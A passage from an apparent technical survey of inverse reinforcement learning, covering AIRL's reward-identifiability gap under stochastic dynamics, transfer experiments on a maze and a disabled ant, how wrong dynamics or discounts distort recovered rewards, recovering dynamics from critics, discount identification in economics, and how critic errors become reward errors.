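The exact optimum requires the learner to match the expert and the classifier to be flexible enough to represent it. Otherwise f partly reflects the learner's remaining mistakes.

### A gap in the proof for random dynamics

Fu and colleagues state AIRL's own guarantee only for deterministic environments. They also give a broader theorem about any IRL method that recovers a state-only reward, and this one requires linked states but not deterministic dynamics. Its proof reaches the equation

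r′(s) − r(s) = γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s)

for every action, where r′ is the recovered reward, and concludes that all possible next states must have the same potential. With deterministic dynamics that is correct. With random dynamics, only the average potential has to be the same for each action, as Kang shows in detail.

A problem with three states, Home, High and Low, is a counterexample to the theorem. At Home the agent can stay, or gamble and land in High or Low with equal probability. In High and Low, both actions lead back to Home. All three states are linked, because Home can lead to each of them. The true rewards are 1 in Home, 4 in High and 0 in Low. Suppose the reward is shaped with a potential of 2 in High, −2 in Low and 0 in Home. The average potential after leaving Home by gambling is 0, the same as after staying, so the shaped reward still depends only on the state. It is 1 in Home and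 2 in both High and Low.

With γ = 0.9 and temperature 1, a softmax agent gambles 64% of the time under either reward. If the gamble always lands in Low instead, an agent with the true rewards gambles only 34% of the time, while an agent with the shaped rewards still gambles 64% of the time. The shaped reward is therefore not disentangled, even though it is state-only and fits the original behaviour perfectly.

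AIRL would recover the wrong reward here. The expert's probability of gambling is the same whether the gamble ends in High or Low, so f must be equal for the two outcomes, and h(High) must equal h(Low). Therefore g gives High and Low the same reward. Training can reach this solution exactly, with D equal to one half everywhere, so the training run would not reveal the error. The error is understandable because the expert never gets to choose between High and Low, so its behaviour contains no information about which it prefers.

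In most random environments, f cannot reach the exact optimum, because it changes with the next state while the expert's log-probability does not. *Enhancing Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Encoding Dynamic Information in Reward Shaping* (2024) therefore learns a model of the dynamics and replaces γh(s′) with its average under the model. Kang observes that f can then match the advantage, up to errors in the model, but that this does not determine the potential. In the gambling example, the true and shaped rewards would both reach the optimum, and which one was learned would depend on chance.

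Recovering a state-only reward requires actions that differ enough in where they lead. In Kang's formulation, the reward is recoverable up to a constant if constants are the only potentials whose average value at the next state does not depend on the action, whatever the current state. Kang calls this a completeness condition on the dynamics.

### The rank condition

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defend AIRL with a different condition. Let P^π be the matrix of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under the expert's policy, and let n be the number of states. They argue that AIRL recovers a disentangled reward if the rank of P^π − I is n − 1, meaning that the matrix sends only one direction to zero. Their argument averages the equation for the recovered reward over the expert's actions, which gives

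b = (γP^π − I)Φ,

where b is the error in the reward, listed state by state. They then consider the solutions with b = 0 and show that, as γ approaches 1, Φ approaches a constant.

The argument fails because b is unknown. Any potential satisfies the averaged equation with a suitable b, and setting b to zero assumes that the reward is already correct. Averaging also discards the requirement that the equation hold for each action separately, which is the only restriction on Φ. In the gambling example, the matrix has rank 2 with three states, so it meets the condition, but the true reward can't be recovered. The rank condition can also hold in a problem with only one action, where the expert's choices carry no information.

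The condition is also not necessary. Zhang and colleagues give a matrix with three states in which the outer two are absorbing and the middle one leads to each of the three with probability 1/3. They conclude that AIRL would fail because the matrix has rank 1, even though its states are all linked. But the matrix is the same whether the randomness comes from the agent's choices or from the environment, and this difference determines whether AIRL can recover the reward. If the agent chooses at random among three deterministic actions in the middle state, the proof for deterministic dynamics applies and AIRL can recover the reward. It cannot if every action leads to a random state with the same probabilities.

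A follow-up paper, *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhou and Zhou, 2024), examines how often the rank condition holds in large environments with unknown dynamics. It models each row of the transition matrix P^π as a random draw from all possible probability distributions over next states. As the number of states grows, P^π − I has exactly one zero singular value, and the others approach 1 (a singular value measures how much a matrix stretches a direction). Simulations with 900 and 2,500 states match this result, and adding a few obstacles changes it little. From this, Zhang and colleagues conclude that poor transfer comes from the reinforcement learning algorithm inside AIRL rather than from AIRL itself.

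That conclusion relies on the rank condition, so it has the same problem. The random matrices also differ from most environments because they let the agent jump from any state to any other, whereas a robot in a maze can reach only nearby positions. AIRL still has good prospects with dynamics this random, but for a different reason. If the transition probabilities of two actions are drawn independently, the differences between them almost surely rule out every potential except a constant.

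### Random problems, a maze and an ant

Fu and colleagues first tested AIRL on problems with 16 states, 4 actions and randomly drawn transition matrices. The agent received a reward of 1 for any action in one state and 0 elsewhere. AIRL recovered this reward up to a constant when g depended only on the state, but recovered a shaped version when g could also depend on the action.

If the transition matrices were stochastic, as the description suggests, the guarantee for deterministic environments did not cover the experiment. The reward could still be identifiable because four actions give three independent comparisons in each state, or 48 equations for 16 unknown potentials, and with random transition probabilities only constant potentials satisfy them all. The success is therefore good evidence about environments whose actions have very different effects, but little evidence about other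 environments.

The larger experiments tested transfer directly in two tasks. In the first, a point in a small maze has to go around a wall on one side during training and on the other during the test. In the second, a simulated four-legged "ant" learns to run forwards, and Fu and colleagues then shrank and disabled its two front legs for the test. They learned a reward in the training environment and used it to train a new policy in the test environment. GAIL has no reward to transfer, so they transferred its policy. The scores are averages over five runs, measured by the true reward.

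| What was transferred | Shifted maze | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |
| AIRL, state-only reward | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| AIRL, reward with actions | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| GAN-GCL, state-only reward | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| GAN-GCL, reward with actions | −40.2 | −44.8 |
| GAIL policy | −29.9 | −58.8 |

In the maze, the state-only reward did almost as well as the true one. With the reward that also depended on actions, the agent followed its old path, which was now blocked. The disabled ant had to turn around and crawl with its two hind legs, a movement the expert never demonstrated. It learned to do this only with the state-only AIRL reward.

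The ant's score of 130.3 is only 41% of the score from training on the true reward. Agents trained on two rewards that differ by a constant should perform about equally well, at least if the task doesn't end early, so AIRL probably did not recover the ant's true reward up to a constant. The restriction to state-only rewards clearly helped, since the same algorithm without it scored −41.4. The simplicity of the reward may also have helped, since g was a linear function of the state in these tasks, while h was a small neural network. Forward speed is normally one of the numbers in the ant's state, so a linear g can express "move forwards" directly and has little capacity to learn the details of a particular way of walking.

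### Later attempts at the same transfers

In 2018, *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* repeated both tests. State-only AIRL scored −8.07 in the maze and 175.5 on the crippled ant, while AIRL with rewards that also depended on actions scored −19.28 and 46.1. State-only rewards again did better, though state-action rewards scored much higher than in the original experiments.

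Other changes to the ant gave mixed results. *oIRL* (2020) shortened one leg and obtained 134.3 with AIRL, again about 40% of the 335.4 from the true reward. On a larger ant, AIRL scored −11.6, while the true reward gave 142.9. *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) used a version of AIRL that reuses old data. This version failed to relearn walking on the original disabled ant but succeeded with a differently modified one. Its results in the maze varied widely between runs. The paper suggests that the leg sizes in the original test may have made relearning easier.

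Ni, Sikchi and colleagues (2020), in *f-IRL*, could not get AIRL to perform well on standard imitation tasks even after extensive tuning. Their own method learns a state-only reward by matching how often the expert visits each state, without a separate network for h. Their claim that this reward is robust to new dynamics rests on Fu and colleagues' broader theorem, so the gap for random dynamics affects it too. (Their comparison on the disabled ant repeats the original 130.3 for AIRL, so it is not a replication.)

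Ni and colleagues had trained AIRL's policy with soft actor-critic, and the choice of algorithm seems to matter. Zhang and colleagues compared soft actor-critic with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which learns only from data collected by the current policy. They tested three changes of maze and two changes to the ant, one of which doubled its leg length. Learning the reward with PPO and then training the new policy with soft actor-critic worked best overall and came close to matching training on the true reward. Rewards learned with soft actor-critic transferred poorly in every test.

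The reasons for this are less clear than the result. The 2024 "Rethinking" paper attributes it to the entropy bonus in soft actor-critic, which adds a policy-dependent term to the recovered reward. But the paper's derivation assumes an expert who maximizes reward alone, and the term disappears if the expert also values entropy, as AIRL assumes. The random-matrix paper attributes it to the weights that correct for using old data, though soft actor-critic does not normally use such weights. In the random-matrix paper's algorithm listing, the transferred reward is the classifier's whole log-odds, f − log π, rather than g. These log-odds are zero everywhere at the exact optimum, so if the code follows the listing, these successes are little evidence about whether g is the true reward.

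Some newer methods aim to improve transfer. *Inversely Learning Transferable Rewards via Abstracted States* (2025) defines the ant's reward on its torso alone, because the torso moves similarly whichever legs are disabled. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead chooses the dynamics under which to observe the expert, since one environment may not reveal the parts of the reward that matter in another.

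### When the true reward depends on actions

Restricting g to states assumes that the expert's reward depends only on the state, which can be false. Fu and colleagues tested the effect of this restriction on four imitation tasks in which the environment did not change. State-only AIRL did somewhat worse than the unrestricted version on all four. The largest difference was on Half-Cheetah, a running robot, where state-only AIRL scored 891.9, compared with 1,839.8 for the unrestricted version and 1,811.2 for the expert. The usual reward for this robot includes a penalty on large motor forces that a function of the state cannot represent, though this may not explain the whole difference.

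In the two-state example, the restriction to state-only rewards prevents the learner from even imitating the expert. Collecting and leaving both end the episode, so under any such reward they have the same Q-value in B. A softmax agent would choose them with equal probability, whereas the expert leaves once in about 22,000 visits. Here the failure is at least visible in the learner's behavior. In a larger problem, g may instead penalize a state feature that usually accompanies the actions that the true reward penalizes. The learner may then imitate the expert fairly well until a change in the dynamics separates the feature from those actions.

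We could try to keep the restriction by adding information to the state. If the state records the previous state and action, every reward that depends on state and action becomes a function of the new state alone, received one step late. But the linking premise then fails. Every state that can follow s records that it came from s, so no other original state can lead to it. The links therefore form a separate group for each original state, and each group has its own undetermined constant. This leaves as many unknown constants as there were original states, the same number as the shaping ambiguity leaves. Recording less can work. If the penalty depends only on which action the agent took, recording the last action is enough, and different states can still lead to the same successors.

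Rawat and Rust note that economic applications rarely have either deterministic dynamics or state-only rewards. Zurcher's replacement cost, for example, depends on the action. An analyst who knows the reward for one action in every state can estimate the log-probabilities by behavioural cloning and use the anchor calculation, which requires neither condition.

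## How the assumed dynamics and discount enter the reward

The anchor calculation, like every use of the inverse Bellman operator, needs values for P and γ, and in practice these are often guesses. An analyst might fit P to logged transitions or take it from a simulator, and might copy γ from a configuration file that someone edited after training.

### Two error formulas

Suppose the critic is exact, so that Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE_P[V(s′)], where the subscript shows which dynamics the average uses. An analyst who has the right discount but assumes dynamics P̂ computes

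Q(s,a) − γE_P̂[V(s′)] = r(s,a) + γ(E_P[V(s′)] − E_P̂[V(s′)]).

With the right dynamics and an assumed discount γ̂, the result is

Q(s,a) − γ̂E_P[V(s′)] = r(s,a) + (γ − γ̂)E_P[V(s′)].

In the two-state example, the true reward for going is 0. If we assume that the road leads to B with probability 0.5 instead of 0.8, the recovered reward is 0.9 × (8 − 5) = 2.7. If we use the right probability but a discount of 0.8 instead of 0.9, the recovered reward is 0.1 × 8 = 0.8. With both mistakes, it is 7.2 − 0.8 × 5 = 3.2. The other three actions end the episode immediately, so their recovered rewards stay correct.

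The dynamics error depends only on how much V differs between the possible next states. It is zero if those states all have the same value, and adding a constant to V everywhere doesn't change it. The discount error depends on the level of V. In a task that never ends, with γ = 0.9, raising every reward by 1 raises every value by 10. If an analyst assumes a discount of 0.8, this makes the error larger by 1 for every action.

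Both errors can be large when γ is close to 1. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, values can range from 0 to 100. Moving 1% of the probability from the best next state to the worst can then change the recovered reward by 0.99, and assuming γ = 0.98 can change it by 1. An environment model that is accurate by ordinary standards can therefore produce errors almost as large as the largest reward.

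An analyst can't detect a wrong assumption about the dynamics from the critic alone, because every P̂ gives a reward that fits the critic perfectly. Adamczyk, Arriojas and colleagues (2022), in *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the same soft Q-function is optimal under any other dynamics if the reward changes by the amount in the first formula. They present this as an advantage, because solving a task in a safe environment also solves a different task in a dangerous one. In the road example, if the road works half the time and the trip itself earns 2.7, going is worth 2.7 + 4.5 = 7.2, as before. The same algebra applies to the discount.

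The mistake matters when someone trains an agent on the recovered reward in the real environment. Suppose waiting in A earned 8 instead of 1. The agent should wait, because going is worth only 7.2, but the recovered reward adds 2.7 for the trip, which makes going seem to be worth 9.9.

A wrong discount can do similar damage. Consider a state where the agent can collect 10 and finish, or stay for another step and earn nothing. With γ = 0.9, the Q-values are 10 and 9. Inverting them with a discount of 0.7 gives staying a reward of 9 − 7 = 2. An agent trained on this reward with a discount of 0.7 still collects at once, because staying for a step first is worth only 2 + 7 = 9. But with the true discount of 0.9, earning 2 per step forever is worth 20, so the agent never collects.

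### Rewards from single transitions

For an exact critic, the single-transition reward Q(s,a) − γV(s′) equals

r(s,a) + γ(E_P[V(s′)] − V(s′)).

The extra term is positive when the next state is worse than average and negative when it is better, so a trip that reached B gave −1.8 and one that ended early gave 7.2. The term averages to zero on the training road, but its standard deviation is 3.6, so estimating the reward for going to within a standard error of 0.1 takes about 1,300 trips.

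If the transitions come from a different environment, the average is wrong no matter how many are used. When the road closes, every trip ends early and the formula gives a reward of 7.2 for setting out, even though the critic is perfect for the environment it was trained in. The formula still gives 1 for waiting, so an agent retrained on these rewards sets out on the closed road.

On a road that works 10% of the time, the average reward is 0.1 × (−1.8) + 0.9 × 7.2 = 6.3. Adding the expected discounted value of reaching B, 0.9, gives 7.2 again. The same happens under any new dynamics P′, because the average reward from single transitions is Q(s,a) − γE_P′[V(s′)], and adding the expected discounted next value gives back Q(s,a). For an optimal critic, soft or hard, the old Q-function therefore solves the Bellman equation in the new environment too. Retraining on these rewards reproduces the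 old policy, so we could copy that policy instead.

The remedy is to average over the training dynamics first and store one number for each state and action. The stored reward for going is then 0, so a retrained agent waits when the road closes. If the true reward depends on the next state, the stored average can still be misleading. The same remedy applies to the rewards that IQ-Learn computes for single transitions, although averaging them does not remove the shaping ambiguity.

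In a deterministic training environment, each action leads to only one next state from a given state, so the single-transition formula returns the correct reward on every recorded transition. The error appears only in a new environment where the same action leads to a different next state.

### Splitting a Q-value into reward and transition

Someone who has the critic and the discount but doesn't know the road's success probability p has one equation for going:

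7.2 = r + 9p.

The reward for going might be 0 if the road leads to B 80% of the time, 7.2 if it never does, or −1.8 if it always does.

With a second critic for the same reward, we can solve for both p and r. If we also have a critic for the agent that tosses a coin in B, then V(B) = 5 and Q(A,go) = 3.6, so 3.6 = r + 4.5p. Combined with the first critic's equation, this gives p = 0.8 and r = 0. An optimal critic trained with a discount of 0.5 would also work, since it gives 4 = r + 5p. A critic trained on some other unknown reward does not help, because each of its Q-values adds another unknown reward.

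With a human demonstrator, the relevant dynamics are the ones the person believes in. Magnac and Thesmar assume that people's expectations match the real transition probabilities, which they acknowledge is a strong assumption. Suppose a traveller wrongly thinks the road works half the time, so going seems worth only 4.5. An analyst who knows that V(B) is 10 and subtracts the true average, 7.2, from 4.5 concludes that the traveller dislikes the trip and gives it a reward of −2.7. The traveller's choices in A are the same under either explanation, so to tell them apart we would need to ask what the traveller believes or find out what they have seen of the road.

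### Recovering the dynamics instead

If the reward is known and the dynamics are not, we can solve the Bellman equation for the next state. Adamczyk (2025), in *Inferring Transition Dynamics from Value Functions*, does this for deterministic environments by rearranging the equation as

V(s′) = (Q(s,a) − r(s,a))/γ

and looking for the state with that value. If the road to B never failed, going would have a Q-value of 9, so the next state would have to be worth 10, which identifies B.

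The method requires every state to have a different value. In a maze with one goal, all squares at the same distance from the goal have the same value, so the Q-values are enough to tell whether a move brings the agent closer, but not always which square it reaches. When values do differ, the Q-values need not be exact. By Adamczyk's bound, if γ = 0.9 and all state values are more than 1 apart, Q-values accurate to within about 0.23 are enough to identify every next state correctly.

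Random dynamics are harder, because each action has a whole list of unknown probabilities. Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, use agents trained on several known reward functions, or goals, in the same environment. Their rewards depend on the state the agent reaches. For a goal g, let M(s′,g) = r(s′,g) + γV(s′,g). The Bellman equation then becomes

Σ P(s′|s,a)M(s′,g) = Q(s,a,g),

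where the sum runs over next states. M and Q are known, so each goal gives one linear equation for the same unknown probabilities.

Q-values for one goal are rarely enough to identify the transition probabilities. Suppose the road could also lead to a state C worth 5. A Q-value of 7.2 could then mean either an 80% chance of reaching B, or a 60% chance of B and a 40% chance of C. An agent trained on a goal that rewards only C would have different Q-values in the two cases.

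Letcher and colleagues prove that, for almost all reward functions, it is enough to have as many goals as states. If an action can lead to at most N states and we know which ones, N − 1 goals are enough, because the probabilities sum to 1. If we don't know which ones, 2N − 1 are enough. In a finite deterministic environment, one goal is almost always enough, because a typical reward function gives each possible next state a different M.

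More policies and discounts for a single reward cannot generally replace more goals. Letcher and colleagues prove this for environments with four or more states. For example, suppose an action leads to one of three rooms that the agent can never leave. Each room's value is its reward per step divided by 1 − γ, whatever the agent does there. Changing the discount rescales all three values equally, so the Q-values determine only the average reward over the rooms, weighted by the probability of reaching each. Since the probabilities must also sum to 1, there are two equations for three unknown probabilities. In the two-state example, a second critic separated reward from transition only because going had so few possible outcomes.

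Letcher and colleagues extract the dynamics with a method they call P-learning, which adjusts a model of the environment until the known rewards and Q-values satisfy the Bellman equation as closely as possible. On a grid of four rooms, recovering the dynamics nearly perfectly required one goal when moves were deterministic, four when wind sometimes pushed the agent off course, and 20 when the agent could also teleport.

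Another experiment used a simulated two-jointed arm trained to reach four fingertip positions. The agent's Q-values were poor, with a normalized squared error of 0.57, yet the model extracted from them had an error of only 0.00012. Policies trained entirely inside that model did nearly as well as optimal ones on new goals, including reaching a given joint velocity, which the original agent was never rewarded for. This success with four goals in a continuous environment goes well beyond what the theorems guarantee.

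In another task, a car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. Letcher and colleagues extracted one model from an agent trained on positions and another from an agent trained on velocities. The two models were about 42 times closer to each other than to the true dynamics, so they must share most of their error. Agreement between two extracted models is therefore weak evidence that either is accurate.

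An analyst could use these methods to recover a lost reward. If several critics from the same environment have known rewards, the analyst can estimate P from them and use it to invert the critic whose reward is missing. With too few known goals, however, the estimate may give the right average next value for those goals but the wrong one for the new critic. In the example with C, a 60% chance of B and a 40% chance of C fits the first goal exactly but would give the wrong reward for a critic that values B and C equally.

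### Two environments or two discounts

When only behaviour is available, the level of the Q-values is missing as well. Observing the softmax traveller on a good road and a bad one was enough to find V(B), and two discounts on the same road work in the same way. With γ = 0.9, the log-odds of going over waiting are 6.2. A second traveller who has the same rewards but a discount of 0.5 has log-odds of 3. Therefore

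r(A,go) − r(A,wait) + 0.72V(B) = 6.2

r(A,go) − r(A,wait) + 0.4V(B) = 3,

which gives V(B) = 10. If the second discount were 0.89, the coefficients of V(B) would differ by only 0.008, and an error of 0.1 in the difference between the log-odds would change V(B) by 12.5.

Cao and colleagues give a general condition for when such a pair of observations determines the reward up to a constant. Adamczyk and colleagues explain it in terms of shaping. Let the second environment have dynamics P̃ and discount γ̃. The reward remains ambiguous if shaping with some potential Φ in the first environment changes it in exactly the same way as shaping with some Ψ in the second:

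γE_P[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s) = γ̃E_P̃[Ψ(s′)] − Ψ(s)

for every state and action. Constant potentials always satisfy this equation, and the condition is that no pair in which both potentials vary does. With n states and k actions, there are nk equations for 2n unknowns, so it usually holds if the actions have sufficiently different effects.

Observing behavior at two discounts does not always determine the reward. In the earlier problem with Home, High and Low, the average potential at the next state is 0 after every action, so the discount multiplies zero. The shaped reward is therefore the same at every discount and explains the behavior of both patient and impatient gamblers. Observing the gambler when the gamble always lands in Low would distinguish the shaped reward from the original.

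The two demonstrators must also have the same reward, but people who differ in patience may well have different rewards. Under Cao and colleagues' theorem, a reward consistent with both demonstrators either doesn't exist or is unique up to a constant. If none exists, either the demonstrators have different rewards or the model of how they choose is wrong.

A deadline can provide the same kind of information as a second demonstrator, because someone with ten steps left behaves differently from someone with two, even if the rewards stay the same. Cao and colleagues prove that this behaviour can determine the rewards up to a constant if we know the reward at the deadline. In a deterministic environment, it is enough that the agent can stay where it starts and that the horizon is at least one step longer than the agent needs to reach any state. If the agent has to move at every step, as in the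 chessboard example, its behaviour doesn't determine the rewards up to a constant at any horizon.

Observing many people in one environment does not have the same effect. In *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Tran, Wan and colleagues (2026) pool the behaviour of agents who have different rewards but face the same dynamics, such as commuters on a rail network, and predict how each would respond if a line closed. They assume that a few shared patterns can describe everyone's choices, so data from commuters who visit a station can inform the estimates for one who never does. This reduces the data needed and speeds up the method, which ran up to 13 times faster with 128 agents than fitting each agent separately.

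Each agent's reward remains ambiguous because every new agent adds its own unknown level in every state. Tran and colleagues remove this ambiguity by assuming that a weighted average of the rewards for the actions in each state is known and the same for every agent. This assumption is a kind of anchor, and if it is wrong, the predictions for the closed line may be wrong too. The method also requires the original environment's discount.

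### How small mistakes grow

An exact critic limits the damage from a wrong discount, because its values are fixed. Rewards inferred from behaviour have no such limit. Suppose a softmax agent has policy π and discount γ. An analyst who assumes γ̂ can explain the behaviour with any reward of the form

α log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ̂E[v(s′)],

where v is any function of the state. With the true discount, the same v would give a reward that differs by (γ − γ̂)E[v(s′)]. This looks like the earlier error formula, except that v is now arbitrary, so the error can be as large as we like even if γ̂ is very close to γ.

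In the earlier example, the agent can collect 10 or stay, and the true discount is 0.9. A softmax agent at temperature 1 collects about 65% of the time. An analyst who assumes a discount of 0.89 and sets v to 1,000 gets rewards of about 999.6 for collecting and 109 for staying. These rewards reproduce the observed behaviour exactly with a discount of 0.89, but with the true discount, staying forever is worth about 1,090, so the agent almost never collects. Wrong dynamics can cause the same problem, because they add an error of γ(E_P[v(s′)] − E_P̂[v(s′)]) to the recovered reward.

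A penalty on large rewards, or a sensible anchor, would rule out a value of 1,000 here. The harm from a slightly wrong discount therefore depends on how the method sets the level.

Skalse and Abate study this sensitivity in general, deriving exact conditions for how far a demonstrator's policy may differ from the standard models before the inferred reward becomes faulty. They also describe 2021 experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of human behaviour led to large errors in the reward, and better models to smaller ones. These results are encouraging, but they cover only the cases tested, and the example above shows that a close model does not guarantee an accurate reward.

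### Estimating the discount from choices

For any discount we assume, some set of rewards fits the observed choices, so we cannot reject a discount from the data alone. Economists usually just pick a plausible one, such as 0.95.

A common way to learn the discount is to look for something that changes the future but leaves the present alone. The traveller's good and bad roads are an example, if the immediate rewards in A are the same on both. The log-odds of going were 6.2 on the good road and −0.1 on the bad one. The chance of reaching B differs by 0.7, which gives

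6.3 = γ × 0.7 × V(B), so γV(B) = 9.

Earlier, we used a known discount of 0.9 to conclude that V(B) = 10. If we instead know that leaving B earns nothing, the traveller's choices in B give V(B) = 10, from which we get γ = 0.9. These observations can determine the discount or the level of the rewards, but not both.

Economists call the assumption about immediate rewards an exclusion restriction. Applied studies have relied on it, for example, to estimate the patience of console buyers from the expected quality of future games. Abbring and Daljord (2018), in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, show that this reasoning can fail in longer problems, where the discount also affects how much the future changes, because V depends on it. The same response can then come from someone who cares little about a large change or a lot about a small one.

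In one example with three states and two actions, discounts of 0.34 and 0.95 both fit the data perfectly under a single exclusion restriction. In general, such a restriction leaves a finite number of candidate discounts if we rule out values very close to 1. Several restrictions can narrow the set further, since the true discount must satisfy all of them.

Magnac and Thesmar had proposed a different restriction that gives a single discount. It compares their two plans from earlier, which start with different actions and then both take the reference action. If the difference in value between the plans is the same in two states, the discount solves a linear equation. In Abbring and Daljord's example, the solution is 0.31. Abbring and Daljord object that this difference already includes part of the future, so it is hard to think of a real situation where the assumption would hold. Many applied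 papers cite the linear result but rely on the simpler assumption about immediate rewards, which does not support that result.

The two assumptions coincide in some useful cases. Replacing a bus engine resets its mileage, so if Zurcher will replace an engine next month, also replacing it now makes no difference to later months. Abbring and Daljord prove that an exclusion restriction gives a single discount in problems of this kind, provided the future differs enough between the states compared and the reference action's reward is known up to a constant. For example, we might compare two of Zurcher's engines that cost the same to run this month, one of which will move to a harder route next month.

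General knowledge about rewards can also help narrow down the discount. *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (Hao, Kasahara and Shimotsu, 2025) turns assumptions from economic theory, such as that payoffs rise with some variable or rise at a decreasing rate, into equations and inequalities in the discount. These can sometimes determine both the discount and the rewards without an anchor action. For example, in the two-state critic, the recovered reward for going is 7.2 − 8γ̂, where γ̂ is the unknown discount. If we know that the trip is unpleasant or neutral, its reward is at most 0, so γ̂ must be at least 0.9. If we also know that the reward is at least −0.4, γ̂ can be at most 0.95.

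All of this relies on knowing the distribution of the unobserved shocks. Abbring and Daljord cite a result by Norets and Tang that any discount between 0 and 1 fits the choices if that distribution is almost unrestricted.

### When discounting is not exponential

Exponential discounting, used so far, weights a reward t steps away by γᵗ. Experiments suggest that hyperbolic discounting, which uses the weight 1/(1 + kt) for some positive k, often fits people's behaviour better. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, illustrate hyperbolic discounting with a gym membership. Buying it gives a reward of −1, exercising at the next step gives −16, and the benefit of 30 comes one step later. With k = 1, the plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 to someone deciding whether to buy. Once they have the membership,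 exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home now seems better.

Exponential discounting is the only kind that never causes such reversals. The inverse Bellman operator relies on this consistency because it sets the future's value now to γ times its value at the next step. In the gym example, the plan to exercise is worth 2 to the buyer before the purchase and −1 after it, and no positive γ makes γ × (−1) equal 2. For a person who buys the membership and keeps to the plan, the operator gives buying a reward of 1 − γ × (−1) = 1 + γ, but the true reward is −1.

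The analyst also has to decide how a person handles the conflict. One person may keep to the original plan, another may buy and then go home, and a third may foresee going home and never buy. People with the same rewards and the same discounting can therefore behave differently.

Skalse and Abate prove that, with non-exponential discounting, behaviour generally does not contain enough information to identify the correct optimal policy, even with unlimited data. With exponential discounting, shaping does not change the optimal policy in the original environment. Non-exponential discounting is mostly not a problem for critics, because the standard training rules use exponential discounting, but it is a serious obstacle to inferring what people want from their behaviour.

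## How critic errors become reward errors

A trained critic is never exact, and its errors carry over into the recovered reward even if the analyst has the right dynamics, discount and rule for V. With a discount of 0.99, the errors can shrink a hundredfold or almost double, depending on how they change from one step to the next.

### The residual identity

Write Q̂ for the critic's estimates and V̂ for the state values that follow from them. The Bellman residual is

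Q̂(s,a) − (r(s,a) + γE[V̂(s′)]),

and the recovered reward is Q̂(s,a) − γE[V̂(s′)]. Subtracting the true reward from the recovered one leaves exactly the residual:

recovered reward − r(s,a) = Bellman residual at (s,a).

This holds for every version of V, as long as both expressions use the same one.

The residual compares the critic with its own later estimates, whereas people usually judge a critic by its distance from the true Q-function. To connect the two, take a fixed policy and let e = Q̂ − Q be the critic's error. Since r = (I − γP^π)Q, inverting the critic gives

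(I − γP^π)(Q + e) = r + e − γP^πe.

The reward error at a state-action pair is the critic's error there minus the discounted average of its errors at the next step. An entropy bonus does not change this error, because the bonus depends only on the policy and cancels.

Let E be the largest absolute error in the critic and D the largest absolute error in the reward. An average of errors can't exceed the largest one, so

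D ≤ (1 + γ)E.

For the other direction, rearrange the identity as e = (reward error) + γP^πe. The right-hand side is never larger than D + γE, so E ≤ D + γE, which gives

E ≤ D/(1 − γ).

Both bounds also hold when V is the maximum or the soft value. If every Q-value in a state is within E of its true value, then so is the maximum, and Kang proves the same for the soft value.

Applying the rearranged identity repeatedly gives e as the sum of the current reward error, γ times the expected reward error one step later, and so on. The critic's error is the Q-function we would get by treating the reward errors as rewards. Small reward errors of the same sign can therefore accumulate into a large value error.

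### Shared errors cancel and opposite errors add

With γ = 0.99, the largest reward error lies between 0.01 and 1.99 times the largest critic error. The lower end applies when every Q-value is wrong by the same amount c in a task that never ends. The reward error is then c − γc = (1 − γ)c, so a critic that is 10 too high everywhere gives rewards that are 0.1 too high. The upper end applies when Q(s,a) is too high by c and the next value is too low by c, so the errors add up to (1 + γ)c.

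Errors that are small relative to the values can be large relative to the rewards. Suppose every step gives a reward of 1 and γ = 0.99, so every value is 100. A 1% error in one Q-value is then as large as the reward. If the critic estimates Q(s,a) as 101 and the next value as 100, the recovered reward is 101 − 0.99 × 100 = 2. If it estimates Q(s,a) as 99 instead, the recovered reward is 0. But if all the values are 1% too high, the recovered reward is also only 1% too high, because 101 − 0.99 × 101 = 1.01.

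In the two-state example, suppose the critic estimates the value of collecting as 12 instead of 10 but has the right value, 7.2, for going. The recovered reward for going is then 7.2 − 0.72 × 12 = −1.44, although the true reward is 0. If Q(A,go) is instead computed from the overestimate, it is 0.72 × 12 = 8.64, and the recovered reward for going is 0 again. The recovered reward for collecting is 12 in both cases, because collecting is the final step and there is no next value to subtract.

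Temporal-difference training tends to produce the second, less harmful pattern. The target for Q(A,go) includes the critic's own value for B, so further updates pull Q(A,go) towards 8.64 while B remains overestimated. The inversion then places the error in the reward for collecting, where it arose.

### Accurate values with inaccurate rewards

Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022) concluded in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* that the Bellman residual is a poor guide to a critic's accuracy. In one of their examples, one critic is too high by 1 everywhere, and another is too high or too low by 1 at random. They are equally accurate, but with γ = 0.99 the residual is 0.01 for the first and about 1 for the second. Raising the first critic's error to 100 makes the residuals equal.

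The Bellman residual is a poor guide to the accuracy of a critic's values, which is a defect when the goal is to estimate those values. For reward recovery, the residual is a better guide than value accuracy because it is the error in the recovered reward. A critic whose values are all off by the same 100 can yield rewards as good as those from a critic with random errors of size 1.

Their experiments show that, in practice, a critic can be accurate in one sense but not the other. They trained critics to evaluate expert policies in five simulated robot tasks, using two methods. Bellman residual minimization adjusts the estimates on both sides of the Bellman equation to reduce the squared residual. Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) takes the next value from an older, fixed copy of the critic, as deep Q-networks do, and adjusts only Q(s,a). The data came from noisy versions of the expert. Because the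 tasks were deterministic, a single next state was enough to compute the residual exactly.

The table gives results for the noisiest data. The reward error is the root-mean-square residual on test transitions, and the value error is expressed as a fraction of the average true value.

| Task | Reward error, residual minimization | Reward error, FQE | Value error, residual minimization | Value error, FQE |
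|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.3 | 12.0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Hopper | 0.5 | 13.0 | 0.63 | 0.22 |
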